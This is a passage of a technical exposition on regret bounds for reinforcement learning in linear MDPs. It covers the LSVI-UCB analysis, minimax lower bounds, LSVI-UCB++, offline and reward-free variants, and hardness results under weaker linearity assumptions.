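where Z = √(uᵀΛ⁻¹u) and u = Σᵢ φᵢηᵢ. The bonus has the form β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), so it covers the error everywhere if β is at least Z + √λ‖w‖. The second part is at most 2H√d, by the bound on the length of w, which in turn needs the bound on the measures.

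This step needs linear transitions, since V is not linear in the features and Bellman completeness would not be enough. If the backup of V were not linear, the formula for ŵ − w would have a third term, a bias that does not disappear with more data. Jin and colleagues show that LSVI-UCB still has a regret bound when this bias is small, with an extra term proportional to T.

### Targets that depend on the data

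It remains to bound the noise Z. If V were a fixed function, chosen before the data came in, each ηᵢ would have mean zero given everything that happened before it. A 2011 theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári covers this case. With λ = 1, it says that after n episodes

Z ≤ H√(d·log(1 + n/d) + 2·log(1/δ))

with probability at least 1−δ. The theorem holds even though the agent chooses its actions in response to earlier results, which the simple regression proof does not allow. It would let us take β of order H√d.

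But the learner computes V from the same episodes that it uses in the regression. For example, suppose the next state is a real number with a continuous distribution, and let V be H at every recorded next state and 0 everywhere else. Every recorded value of V is H, but its expected value is 0, so a regression on these targets is wrong by H however many episodes the learner records. To rule out such cases, the proof must use the fact that LSVI-UCB cannot produce arbitrary functions.

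Every V that it produces has the form

V(s) = min{ max over a of [φ(s,a)·w + √(φ(s,a)ᵀMφ(s,a))], H }

where M = β²Λ⁻¹, and w now stands for the estimated weights. A vector of d numbers and a d × d matrix therefore describe the function completely. The covering argument lays a fine grid over all possible vectors and matrices, such that every V is within ε, in all states at once, of some function on the grid. Two functions with similar parameters are close in every state because feature vectors have length at most 1, and neither the maximum nor the cap can move them further apart. The square root requires some care. A change of size x in M can change V by √x, so the grid for M needs a spacing of order ε² where the grid for w needs only ε. The logarithm of the number of grid functions is at most

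d·log(1 + 4L/ε) + d²·log(1 + 8√d·β²/(λε²))

where L is the greatest possible length of w. The numbers of states and actions do not appear.

We can apply the theorem to every function on the grid, with the failure probability δ divided by the size of the grid. This replaces log(1/δ) with a quantity of order d², times a logarithm, so Z is at most of order dH. The actual V is not on the grid, but for ε = dH/k the resulting error is negligible.

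The d² comes from the matrix in the bonus. Without that matrix, each V would have only d parameters and β of order H√d would be enough, so the covering argument makes β larger by a factor of √d. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) has the same d² and also attributes it to covering the d × d Gram matrices.

The choice of β is circular, because β has to exceed Z, and the bound on Z depends on the size of the grid, which depends on β. But β affects the bound on Z only through a logarithm. If β = c·dH√ι, the bound grows like √(log c) while β grows linearly in c, so β exceeds the bound when c is large enough.

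The cap at H is also essential to the argument. The noise ηᵢ is as large as the range of V. Without the cap, that range would include the bonuses from all later steps, and β at each step would have to be about d times the range of V at the following step. The required bonuses would again grow exponentially in H, by a factor of about d per step.

### Optimism by backward induction

With this choice of β, with high probability, the estimate φ·ŵ differs from the true backup of V by at most the bonus, simultaneously for every state-action pair, step and episode. The learner's Q is then never below the optimal Q⋆.

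The proof works backwards through the episode. After the last step, the learner's values and the optimal values are both zero. Suppose the learner's values at step h+1 are at least the optimal ones. Then the true backup of the learner's values is at least the true backup of the optimal values, which is Qₕ⋆. The regression estimate plus the bonus is at least the true backup of the learner's values, so it is also at least Qₕ⋆. This still holds after capping at H, since Qₕ⋆ is at most H.

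The induction relies on the fact that raising a function never lowers its expected value. This holds for the true transition probabilities because they are nonnegative, but it can fail for the transition estimate implicit in least squares, which can give negative weight to some recorded states. The proof therefore compares everything with the true backup, which it can do only because the regression targets the true backup. Without linear transitions, this comparison would fail and the value estimate could fall below Q⋆ at some state-action pair. An agent might then avoid the best action, collect no more data on it and never correct the mistake.

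### From optimism to a sum of bonuses

Since the agent's estimate V₁ᵏ is at least the optimal value, the regret of episode k is at most V₁ᵏ minus the true value of the agent's policy πₖ, both at the starting state. We can bound this difference without knowing the optimal policy.

Let δₕ be the difference between the learner's value and the true value of πₖ at the state that the agent reaches at step h. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so the learner's value of that state is the estimate for the action taken. That estimate is at most the reward plus the expected value of Vₕ₊₁ᵏ at the next state, plus two bonuses, one for the regression error and one that the algorithm added. The true value of πₖ is the same reward plus its own expected value at the next state. Subtracting one from the other gives

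δₕ ≤ E[δₕ₊₁] + 2β√(φₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φₕ)

where φₕ is the feature vector of the pair that the agent visits. The difference at step h+1 enters with a factor of exactly 1. Repeating the inequality for the following steps leaves only the bonuses that the agent meets along the way, plus some luck, since the next state it reaches may differ from the average. The learner fixes its estimates before the episode begins, so the luck averages out to zero, and over all T steps it adds no more than 2H√(Tι) with high probability. Therefore

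Regret(K) ≤ 2β Σₖ Σₕ √(φₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φₕ) + 2H√(Tι)

Only pairs that the agent visits appear in this sum, so even a large overestimate of an action's value adds no regret if the agent never takes that action. An episode can have high regret only if the agent passes through feature directions that the data cover poorly, and doing so improves the coverage.

### The elliptical potential lemma

The last part of the proof shows that the agent cannot keep finding badly covered directions. Fix a step h and write xₖ for φᵀΛ⁻¹φ at the pair visited in episode k. Adding that pair to the Gram matrix changes its determinant according to

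det(Λ + φφᵀ) = det(Λ)·(1 + xₖ)

The determinant starts at 1 when λ = 1, so after K episodes it is the product of all the factors 1 + xₖ. It cannot be very large. The eigenvalues of the matrix sum to at most d + K, because each feature vector has length at most 1, and their product is largest when they are all equal. The determinant is therefore at most (1 + K/d)^d. Taking logarithms, the sum of log(1 + xₖ) is at most d·log(1 + K/d). Each xₖ lies between 0 and 1, where x is at most 2·log(1 + x), so

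Σₖ xₖ ≤ 2d·log(1 + K/d)

This is the elliptical potential lemma. The bonuses contain √xₖ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of √xₖ is at most √(2dK·log(1 + K/d)). With d = 10 and K = 100,000 episodes, the xₖ sum to at most 184 and the average √xₖ is at most 0.043. With tabular features, the lemma bounds the sum of 1/√n over all visits by a term of order √(SAK), where n is the number of visits to the state-action pair so far.

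This step needs only bounded feature vectors and a finite d, not linear transitions, and it came to reinforcement learning from linear bandits. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) calls the result long-known and gives a new proof. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) shows that the argument cannot avoid the logarithm, even in one dimension. With infinitely many features, the bound in terms of d is useless, but the logarithm of the determinant can still be small, and the kernel version of the theory uses it in place of d.

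Now we can put the pieces together. Each of the H steps contributes at most 2β times √(2dKι), and β is of order dH√ι, so the regret is at most of order

dH · H · √(dK) · ι = √(d³H⁴K) · ι

One factor of H comes from the size of the values and the other from the number of steps. The d^(3/2) consists of three factors of √d, which come from regression in d dimensions, the covering argument, and the elliptical potential lemma. The term for random variation is smaller than the product of these factors.

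### What the bound means in numbers

Rewards are at most 1 per step, so regret cannot exceed T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound √(d³H³T) is smaller than T only when T exceeds d³H³. For d = H = 10, the bound is 1,000√T, so it is informative only after a million steps, or 100,000 episodes. After 100 million steps, the bound is 10 million, an average loss of at most 1 per episode out of a possible 10.

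In general, an average loss of ε per episode requires about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues state d³H³/ε², but dividing their regret bound by the number of episodes, K, gives the larger number.

The constants and logarithms greatly affect the regret bound. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses the explicit value β = 78dH√(log(2dT/δ)) for the same algorithm. If we put this value into the sum of bonuses with d = H = 10 and δ = 0.01, the regret bound becomes smaller than T only after about five trillion episodes.

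With this β, the algorithm learns nothing in the first 100,000 episodes. For a run of that length, β is about 36,000. No feature vector in a linear MDP with d = 10 is shorter than 1/√10, so the factor √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) cannot fall below about 0.001 during the run, even for a direction the agent visits in every episode. Every bonus is therefore at least about 36, far above the cap of 10, so all the estimated values stay at 10 and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. A smaller β may work much better in practice, but the proof does not cover it. Zhang and colleagues tested a practical implementation of LSVI-UCB++, a refinement of LSVI-UCB, on artificial linear MDPs with at most ten states and ten actions, and the regret grew roughly logarithmically.

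The tabular benchmark is √(H²SAT), so LSVI-UCB has a smaller bound when the number of state-action pairs, SA, exceeds d³H, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = H = 10, that means more than 10,000 pairs. The largest random problem in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues has 100 pairs, eight features and ten steps, so the tabular bound is about one-seventh of LSVI-UCB's. For a problem as large as Go, LSVI-UCB has a far smaller bound if a small set of features makes the problem linear. LSVI-UCB++ lowers the bound further, by a factor of √(dH).

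## How good can guarantees in linear MDPs get?

No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of dH√T in every linear MDP with d features. Since T = KH, this lower bound equals d√(H³K). The regret bound for LSVI-UCB, √(d³H³T), is larger by a factor of √(dH). Later algorithms match the lower bound, but their guarantees only become better than LSVI-UCB's after an enormous number of episodes.

### An environment that is hard for every algorithm

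Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári prove the lower bound in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020). Their environment is a chain of states x₁, x₂, … and one good state. At step h, the agent is in xₕ and either jumps to the good state, which gives reward 1 at every remaining step, or moves on to xₕ₊₁ and receives nothing. An action is a list of d−1 signs, so there are 2^(d−1) actions, and each step has its own hidden list. The chance of a jump is 1/H, plus a small amount b for every sign in the action that agrees with the hidden list, minus b for every sign that disagrees.

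A learner with one wrong sign at one step lowers its chance of a jump by 2b. In the first half of the episode a jump is worth at least H/2, so the mistake costs an amount of order bH per episode. To correct it, the learner has to notice a change of 2b in the frequency of an event whose probability is about 1/H. Over K episodes this frequency fluctuates by about 1/√(HK). If b is a small multiple of that number, the learner cannot identify the hidden signs reliably even at the end of the run, and a constant fraction of its signs stays wrong. With about d signs at each of H steps, the total loss is of order

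K · dH · bH = d√(H³K)

The theorem requires K to be at least (d−1)²H/2, which keeps the biases small enough for all the probabilities to stay positive.

This environment is a linear mixture, but the chance of a jump is also linear in the signs of the action, so it is also a linear MDP. Its features are a constant, the d−1 signs and an indicator for the good state. Hu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use this to extend the bound to linear MDPs.

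The tabular benchmark, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as √(SAH³K), depends on H and K in the same way as the linear rate but has SA in place of d². With tabular features, where d = SA, the linear rate is worse by a factor of √(SA). This is because the linear rate describes the hardest linear MDPs, which have exponentially many actions. For d = H = 10, the hard environment has 12 states and 512 actions, or 6,144 state-action pairs, while d² is 100.

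### Weighting samples by their variance

LSVI-UCB sets its bonus as if the noise in every regression target were of order H, the full range of the value function. In the hard environment, a jump is worth up to H and happens with probability about 1/H, so the variance of the noise is about H and its standard deviation is only about √H.

Something similar holds in every MDP. If each reward is a fixed function of state and action, the variance of an episode's total reward equals the expected sum, over its steps, of the variance of the next state's value under the agent's policy. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. A single step can therefore have variance of order H², but the average over the H steps is at most of order H.

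LSVI-UCB++, the algorithm of *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, exploits this by dividing each squared error in the regression by an estimate σᵢ² of that sample's variance. The Gram matrix becomes

Λₕ = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ/σᵢ² + λI

After the rescaling, all the noise has size about 1, and β can be of order √d once the covering cost is gone, as described below. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path is at most

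β · √(Σσ²) · √(Σ φᵀΛ⁻¹φ/σ²)

where the sums run over all steps and episodes. The first factor is about √d. The second is about H√K, since the variances in one episode add up to about H². The third is √(dH) up to logarithms, by the elliptical potential lemma applied at each of the H steps. Their product is d√(H³K). If every σ² were H², the second factor would be √(H³K), and the bound would be larger by √H.

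In a linear MDP, the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in the features, so the learner can estimate the variance with two regressions, one for the expected value of V² and one for the expected value of V. The variance estimate is the first minus the square of the second. Variance-based confidence bounds also contain a term for the largest error that a single sample can cause. The algorithm keeps that term small by raising σᵢ, and so lowering the weight, for samples in poorly covered directions.

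### Why the value function must change rarely

The remaining factor of √d comes from the covering argument, which LSVI-UCB needs because its value estimate V depends on the data. The optimal value function V⋆ is unknown but fixed, so the concentration theorem applies to it directly, with no grid. The proof for LSVI-UCB++ therefore splits V into V⋆ and the difference V − V⋆. The difference still needs a grid, but both it and its variance shrink as the agent learns. Eventually the noise from V⋆ dominates, and the √d from the grid appears only in terms that grow more slowly with K.

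The algorithm needs an upper bound on V − V⋆ to set the weights, but V⋆ is unknown. So it also computes a pessimistic value estimate by subtracting a bonus instead of adding one. The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates is an upper bound on V − V⋆, and the algorithm adds a multiple of this gap to σ².

This creates another problem, because the algorithm sets a sample's weight when it records the sample but reuses the sample in every later regression, with a later V. The weight stays valid only if V − V⋆ never grows again. LSVI-UCB++ guarantees this by taking the minimum of each new estimate and the previous one. But a minimum of many functions is more complicated, so after n updates the logarithm of the grid size is about n·d² instead of d². If the algorithm updated V in every episode, n would be as large as K.

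LSVI-UCB++ therefore updates V only when the determinant of a Gram matrix doubles, a rule that also shortens its runtime, so n is at most about dH. The logarithm of the grid size is then about d³H, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the length of the run. Rare switching helps remove the √d indirectly, by keeping the grid small enough to use the minimum, which the split between V⋆ and V − V⋆ relies on.

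### A flawed proof and an enormous threshold

Hu and colleagues had announced the optimal rate before LSVI-UCB++. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB+, also weights samples by variance and separates V⋆ from V − V⋆. But it bounded V − V⋆ over time with a separate "over-optimistic" value function, whose construction contained an error. The LSVI-UCB++ paper and a concurrent paper by Agarwal, Jin and Zhang both identified the error. The corrected version of LSVI-UCB+ uses rare switching instead, and in its erratum Hu and colleagues credit the other two papers with reaching the optimal rate first. Agarwal, Jin and Zhang kept an over-optimistic function and avoided the error by using a policy that depends on more than the current state.

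These bounds match the optimal rate only in their leading term. Ignoring logarithms, the full bound for LSVI-UCB++ is of order d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸. For d = H = 10, the second term is 10^15, and the first term exceeds it only after 10^25 episodes. Below about 10^23 episodes, the older LSVI-UCB bound is smaller. The corrected bound for LSVI-UCB+ is dH√T + H⁶d⁹, whose first term dominates once T exceeds H¹⁰d¹⁶, or 10^26 steps in the same example. Hu and colleagues also state a lower threshold of max(H⁴d¹⁰, H⁵d⁶), or 10^14 steps, but it does not follow from their theorem.

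The result therefore establishes how regret grows with K in the long run, but it does not show that LSVI-UCB++ learns faster than LSVI-UCB in a run of realistic length. The large second term may be due more to the proof than to the algorithm.

### When the best action is clearly better

The biases in the hard environment are of order 1/√(HK), so the problem gets harder as the run gets longer. But in a fixed environment, an agent that keeps learning should eventually stop making mistakes.

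The gap of an action is V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s,a), the amount an agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Let Δ be the smallest gap that is not zero, over all states, actions and steps. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* shows that if Δ is positive, the regret of LSVI-UCB is of order d³H⁵·log(T)/Δ, up to further logarithms. Zhang and colleagues improve this for a slightly modified LSVI-UCB++ to

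d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵

up to logarithms. Their proof looks only at the L episodes in which the agent takes a suboptimal action, and only at the part of each episode from the first such action onwards. An optimistic agent takes a suboptimal action only if it overestimates that action by at least Δ, so the total overestimate X is at least ΔL. On the other hand, the variance-weighted sum of bonuses over L episodes limits X to about d√(H³L), plus a constant. Replacing L by X/Δ gives X ≤ d√(H³X/Δ), and so X ≤ d²H³/Δ. Since the regret is at most X in expectation, the square-root bound becomes one that grows only logarithmically with K.

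When d = H = 10, the new bound's second term is 10^11, so the bound is below LSVI-UCB's 10^8/Δ only when Δ is less than about 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues also prove two lower bounds. The first applies to a broad class of algorithms, including LSVI-UCB++, that use ridge regression with a bonus like LSVI-UCB's. Once K is large enough, these algorithms incur regret of order at least d²H³/Δ in some linear MDP. The second applies to all algorithms and is of order dH³·log(K)/Δ, which improves on the earlier dH/Δ. Its proof uses pairs of environments where an action is optimal in one and suboptimal in the other. A learner that tries the action often loses reward in one environment, and a learner that rarely tries it cannot tell the two apart. The two bounds leave open whether an algorithm that explores differently could reduce regret by a factor of d.

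Some other analyses give a regret bound that, with high probability, does not grow with K. This is consistent with the log(K) in the lower bound, which is on expected regret. Turning a high-probability bound into a bound on expected regret requires a failure probability of about 1/K, which makes the bound grow with log(K).

The assumption Δ > 0 is strong when there are infinitely many states. If the values vary continuously and the best action changes from one region to another, the gap shrinks to zero at the boundary, so Δ = 0 and the bound is infinite.

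To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues compared LSVI-UCB++ with LSVI-UCB and with Cert-LSVI-UCB, an algorithm designed for gap-dependent guarantees. They gave all three the true rewards, ran each for 20,000 episodes, and averaged the results over ten environments. One family of environments had random features, transitions and rewards. In the other, only the first action mattered. It led either to states with a reward of 1 at each of the nine remaining steps or to states with no reward. The best action reached the rewarding states with probability about 0.6, eight others reached them slightly less often, and one reached them much less often. The researchers set Δ to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 by adjusting these probabilities.

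LSVI-UCB++ had the lowest regret in both families, and its regret fell as Δ rose. Part of the advantage may come from the choice of constants. LSVI-UCB ran with β = dH, which is 80 in the environments with controlled gaps, while LSVI-UCB++ ran with β = √d, about 2.8, on rescaled noise. Those environments have only three distinct kinds of first action. If LSVI-UCB divided its 20,000 episodes evenly among them, each bonus would still be about 1 at the end, more than any of the four values of Δ.

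### Learning from a fixed dataset

Optimism makes no sense for a learner that cannot collect more data, because an overestimate would never meet the evidence that corrects it. Such a learner should be pessimistic. Pessimistic value iteration runs the same backward regression as LSVI-UCB, but subtracts the bonus:

Qₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)·wₕ − β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s,a))

with the result capped between 0 and H. The agent then follows the greedy policy for these estimates.

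With β of order dH up to logarithms, as for LSVI-UCB, the subtracted bonus covers the regression error with high probability. The estimates are then never above the true values of the greedy policy, so the policy's shortfall is at most V⋆ minus the estimated value. At each step, the estimate for the optimal action lies below its true backup by at most two bonuses. Following the optimal policy from the first step to the last gives

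V⋆ − V^π ≤ 2β · Σₕ E⋆[√(φₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φₕ)]

where π is the learned policy and E⋆ averages over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. In the online proof, the bonuses lie along the learner's own path. Here they lie along the optimal policy's path, so the dataset needs to cover only what the optimal policy does. A record of expert play can be enough, even if it contains no bad moves. The coverage constant in Jamieson's guarantee is more demanding, because it involves every direction that some policy could visit.

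Suppose that n recorded episodes cover the optimal policy's directions at least as well as cn episodes of the optimal policy itself would, for some constant c. The expectation at each step is then at most √(d/(cn)), and the shortfall is of order

d^(3/2)H²/√(cn)

up to logarithms. Reaching a shortfall of ε takes about d³H⁴/(cε²) episodes, the same as for LSVI-UCB online when c = 1.

In the two-feature example from the last section, the data contain only 99 actions with p = 1, so the bonuses are 0.1β for p = 1 and β for p = 0. An optimistic agent adds these bonuses to its value estimates and so leans toward p = 0. A pessimistic agent subtracts them and prefers p = 1 unless the predicted advantage of p = 0 is larger than 0.9β. If p = 1 is optimal, this step adds at most 0.2β to the pessimistic agent's shortfall.

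### Exploring before there is a reward

In reward-free exploration, the agent explores for K episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy without further interaction. This is useful when many tasks share one environment, or when the designer expects to revise the reward.

LSVI-UCB can explore with its own uncertainty as the reward. Before each episode, the agent computes the bonus for each state-action pair, caps it at H and divides it by H. It then runs LSVI-UCB with the result as the reward, which steers it toward the parts of the environment that its data cover worst.

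The regret proof limits the sum of the agent's value estimates over the K episodes to the order of √(d³H⁴K), because the elliptical potential lemma bounds both the artificial rewards and the added bonuses. By optimism, each estimate is at least the largest artificial reward that any policy could collect. Bonuses only shrink as data accumulate, so if every episode begins in the same state, no policy can collect more than about √(d³H⁴/K) in artificial reward after K episodes. Multiplying by H gives a bound of √(d³H⁶/K) on the actual bonuses, which holds for every policy at once.

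When the reward arrives, the learner runs least-squares value iteration once on the recorded data. Its shortfall is at most twice the sum of bonuses along the path of a policy, and therefore at most of order ε after about

d³H⁶/ε²

episodes, up to logarithms. The same data serve every linear reward function, because the grid in the covering argument already includes every possible weight vector. This argument needs H² times as many episodes as LSVI-UCB does when it sees the reward from the start.

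### Other kinds of feedback and other goals

Researchers also use linear MDPs to study what happens when the feedback or the goal changes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each episode into m equal segments and give the learner one signal per segment, much as a person might rate short clips of a self-driving car's behaviour.

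If the signal is a noisy sum of the segment's rewards and the transitions are known, the best possible regret is of order d√(HK), up to logarithms, whatever the number of segments. The result is very different if the signal is a yes or a no whose probability is a logistic function of that sum. With rewards between −r and r, the lower bound is then of order

e^(Hr/(2m)) · d√(Km)

and the upper bound has the same exponential factor. When a segment's total is far from zero, nearly all the answers are the same, so each one reveals little. With H = 10 and r = 1, going from one segment to ten lowers this bound by a factor of about 28. With unknown transitions the upper bounds keep this pattern but gain terms that grow as H²√K, and the paper proves no matching lower bounds for that case.

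*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) replaces the usual goal with maximizing a concave function of how often the agent visits each state-action pair. The goal might be to match an expert's visits, or to spread visits as evenly as possible, which is another way to explore without a reward. The gradient of this function acts as a reward, but it changes with the policy, so the agent has to estimate how often its current policy visits each pair. The linear structure makes this possible because the probability of being in state s at some step is the inner product of μ(s) and the expected feature vector at the previous step. The agent estimates the expected features by regression on data from earlier policies. It estimates μ(s) only for states it has already reached and sets it to zero elsewhere.

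The number of episodes needed grows as 1/ε², as in ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from an error caused by restricting the agent to a simple class of policies. The constants are worse, because the number of episodes also grows with the square of a constant that measures how fast the gradient can change. When the goal is even visits, this constant is 1/τ, where τ is a smoothing parameter. A smaller τ brings the goal closer to true entropy but requires many more episodes.

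## Can the assumption be weakened without losing the guarantees?

The guarantee for LSVI-UCB assumes that the backup of every bounded function is linear in the features, although the algorithm only backs up a small family of these functions. Under some weaker assumptions, the number of episodes needed still grows only polynomially with d and H, but most algorithms that achieve this take far too long to run. If only the optimal Q-function is linear, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially.

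### Three weaker assumptions

The mildest assumption, linear Q⋆, is that the optimal Q-function is linear in the known features, with unknown weights at each step. A stronger one, linear Q^π, is that every policy's Q-function is linear in those features. Linear Bellman completeness means that Bellman backups of linear functions stay linear.

A linear MDP satisfies all three conditions. If Q^π is linear for every policy, then Q⋆ is linear, because the optimal policy is one of them. Completeness also implies linear Q⋆, because H backups starting from the zero function produce Q⋆.

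The inherent Bellman error measures how far an environment is from completeness. For each linear function, we can find the linear function that best fits its Bellman backup. The inherent Bellman error is the largest error of this fit at any state-action pair, for the worst choice of the original function. It is zero under completeness.

Every policy's Q-function, Q^π, can be linear in the features even when the environment is not a linear MDP. *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) and *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) both use examples like the following. An agent starts in a state with two actions. The first gives reward 1 and leads to a state where every action gives reward 0. The second gives reward 0 and leads to a state where every action gives reward 1. Let the only feature be 1 for both starting actions and for every action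 in the state reached by the second action, and 0 elsewhere. Every policy's Q-function equals this feature, so Q^π is linear. But the environment is not a linear MDP with this feature, because the two starting actions have the same feature value and different rewards.

It is not Bellman complete either. If the function for the second step is θ times the feature, its backup is 1 at one starting action and θ at the other. A linear function must give both actions the same value, so the backup is linear only when θ = 1. If θ can range from −1 to 1, the inherent Bellman error is 1, because at θ = −1 the backup's values are 1 and −1, and the best single value, 0, differs from each by 1.

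A small change gives an environment that is complete but does not have linear Q^π. Let the two starting actions, again with identical features, give no reward and lead to states u and v. In each of these states, one action has features (1, 0) and reward 1, and the other has features (0, 1) and reward 0. The backup of a linear function with weights (θ₁, θ₂) is max(θ₁, θ₂) at both starting actions, so the environment is complete. But a policy that takes the rewarded action in u and the other action in v gives the starting actions values of 1 and 0, although their features are the same. Neither condition therefore implies the other, though some environments satisfy both.

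Linear Q⋆ is much weaker than both, because any MDP satisfies it with a single feature, Q⋆ itself. Suppose one starting action leads to a state whose actions are worth 1 and 0, and another leads to a state whose actions are both worth 0.5. With Q⋆ as the feature, the starting actions have features 1 and 0.5. Under a policy that picks the action worth 0, the starting actions are worth 0 and 0.5. These values are not a multiple of the features, so the policy's value function is not linear. Completeness also fails, because −Q⋆ is linear but its backup is 0 at the first starting action and −0.5 at the second.

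Completeness covers the linear quadratic regulator, which is not a linear MDP in the obvious features. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* that least-squares value iteration can diverge without completeness. But adding features can destroy completeness, a weakness that Ke and colleagues trace to Chen and Jiang. In the example with states u and v, adding a feature that is 1 in u and 0 everywhere else breaks completeness, because the backup of this feature is 1 at one starting action and 0 at the other, which is not linear. By contrast, adding features never makes a linear Q^π nonlinear. This difference matters when one hopes to satisfy an assumption by using a very large set of features.

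For online learning, the state of knowledge is as follows.

| Assumption | Episodes needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | polynomial | polynomial |
| Linear Q^π | polynomial | polynomial algorithm known for deterministic transitions |
| Linear Bellman completeness | polynomial | polynomial algorithms known for deterministic transitions or very few actions |
| Q⋆ and V⋆ both linear, very few actions | polynomial | not polynomial, under a standard conjecture |
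| Linear Q⋆ only | exponential in the worst case | exponential in the worst case |

### Features that are slightly wrong

The guarantees can fail when linearity is only approximate. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that learning can take exponentially many episodes when the features fit every policy's Q-function only up to an error δ.

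Their environment is a binary tree with H levels. The agent goes left or right at each level, and exactly one leaf gives a reward of 1. Each node gets its own feature vector of length about 1, and any two of these vectors have an inner product of at most δ in absolute value. The number of such vectors that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d, so about H/δ² dimensions are enough for the whole tree.

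Whatever the policy, at most one node per level leads to the reward, because there is only one path to the rewarding leaf. Use the feature vector of that node as the weight vector. The linear prediction is then about 1 at that node and at most δ in size at every other, so it is nearly right everywhere. But the prediction is of no use to a learner that does not know which node to pick, and no leaf except the right one gives any hint. Finding a policy within 1/2 of the best takes on the order of

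min(2^H, exp(dδ²/16))

episodes. With H = 100 and δ = 0.1, about 111,000 features are enough to make this 2^100, or 10^30.

The result holds even if the learner knows the tree in advance, so the difficulty is not exploration in the usual sense. The result also does not depend on an unusual choice of features, since random unit vectors work. If δ is exactly zero and the environment is deterministic, Wen and Van Roy's 2013 algorithm needs only polynomially many episodes.

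Du and colleagues prove the same bound when every transition probability is within δ of a linear function. Small errors spread over exponentially many next states can add up to a large total, and algorithms for linear MDPs tolerate errors only when their sum over all next states is small.

Knowing that the optimal policy has a simple form helps even less. In the same tree, if the single feature is +1 for going left and −1 for going right, the optimal policy is linear, with one sign to learn per level. The agent still has to find the right combination of signs by trial and error.

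### When only the optimal Q-function is linear

Du and colleagues left open whether efficient learning is possible when Q⋆ is exactly linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári showed in 2020 that any learner needs a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H, even with a simulator. The lecture notes *Planning under q⋆ realizability* explain their proof.

Their environment is a tree with exponentially many actions at every node. One hidden action is best everywhere, and the other actions give no reward until the last step, where rewards are random with averages of order (2/3)^H. A learner can guess the hidden action, which is hopeless among so many, or try to detect the last-step rewards, which are almost always lost in the noise. With H = 50, their average is roughly one billionth.

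In this tree, the difference between the best action and the others shrinks to almost nothing by the last step. If the best action is always better by a constant gap, a simulator is enough. The learner starts at the last step and estimates Q⋆ from well-chosen pairs until its error is below half the gap. Its greedy action is then exactly optimal in every state. Following this optimal policy gives it unbiased samples of Q⋆ for the previous step, so it can repeat the procedure backwards without passing error from one step to the next.

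Without a simulator, learning a linearly realizable MDP can take exponentially many samples even with a constant suboptimality gap. Wang, Wang and Kakade prove this in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, using an environment simple enough to check by hand.

Take m unit vectors v₁, …, vₘ in d dimensions such that any two have an inner product between −1/4 and 1/4. There is room for about e^(d/128) of them. Each vector stands for both a state and an action, and action j in state i is an attempt to move to state j. The attempt succeeds with probability

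pᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ + 1/2

which lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Otherwise the agent falls into a terminal state, where it receives nothing more. The agent cannot choose action i in state i.

One action, ∗, is the best, but the agent does not know which. Taking it in state i gives reward pᵢ∗ and sends the agent to the terminal state. Every other action j gives reward −pᵢⱼ/2, except at the last step, where it gives pᵢⱼ(vⱼ·v∗).

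Now let the features be φ(i,j) = pᵢⱼvⱼ, which the learner can compute without knowing ∗. The claim is that Q⋆(i,j) = φ(i,j)·v∗ at every step. At the last step this is just the definition of the reward. Suppose it holds at the following step. The best action in state j is then ∗, so that state is worth vⱼ·v∗ + 1/2. Action j in state i is therefore worth

−pᵢⱼ/2 + pᵢⱼ(vⱼ·v∗ + 1/2) = pᵢⱼ(vⱼ·v∗)

as claimed. The negative reward exactly cancels the 1/2. The hidden action is worth at least 1/4 in every state, and any other action is worth at most 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, so the gap is at least 1/16.

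Before the last step, the rewards and transitions of ordinary actions are the same whichever action is the hidden one. The agent therefore learns about the hidden action in an episode only if it takes that action or survives to the last step. With d = 3,000 and H = 100, there are about 15 billion actions, and the chance of survival is below one in a trillion. Because an episode lasts at most four steps on average before the agent falls into the terminal state, testing half of the actions would take nearly two billion episodes. Until the agent finds the hidden action, it earns at least 1/4 less reward per episode than the optimal policy.

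A simulator makes this particular environment easy. The learner can query the last step directly, where the reward is φ(i,j)·v∗ without noise, so d queries with linearly independent feature vectors determine v∗.

Wang and colleagues also give conditions under which a gap does make online learning feasible. One is hypercontractivity, which limits how much rare events can dominate the features. In every direction, the feature's average fourth power must be at most a constant times the square of its average second power. For mean-zero Gaussian features, the constant is 3. In the hard environment, the agent survives to a late step with some tiny probability q, and the features at that step are zero otherwise, so the constant is at least 1/q.

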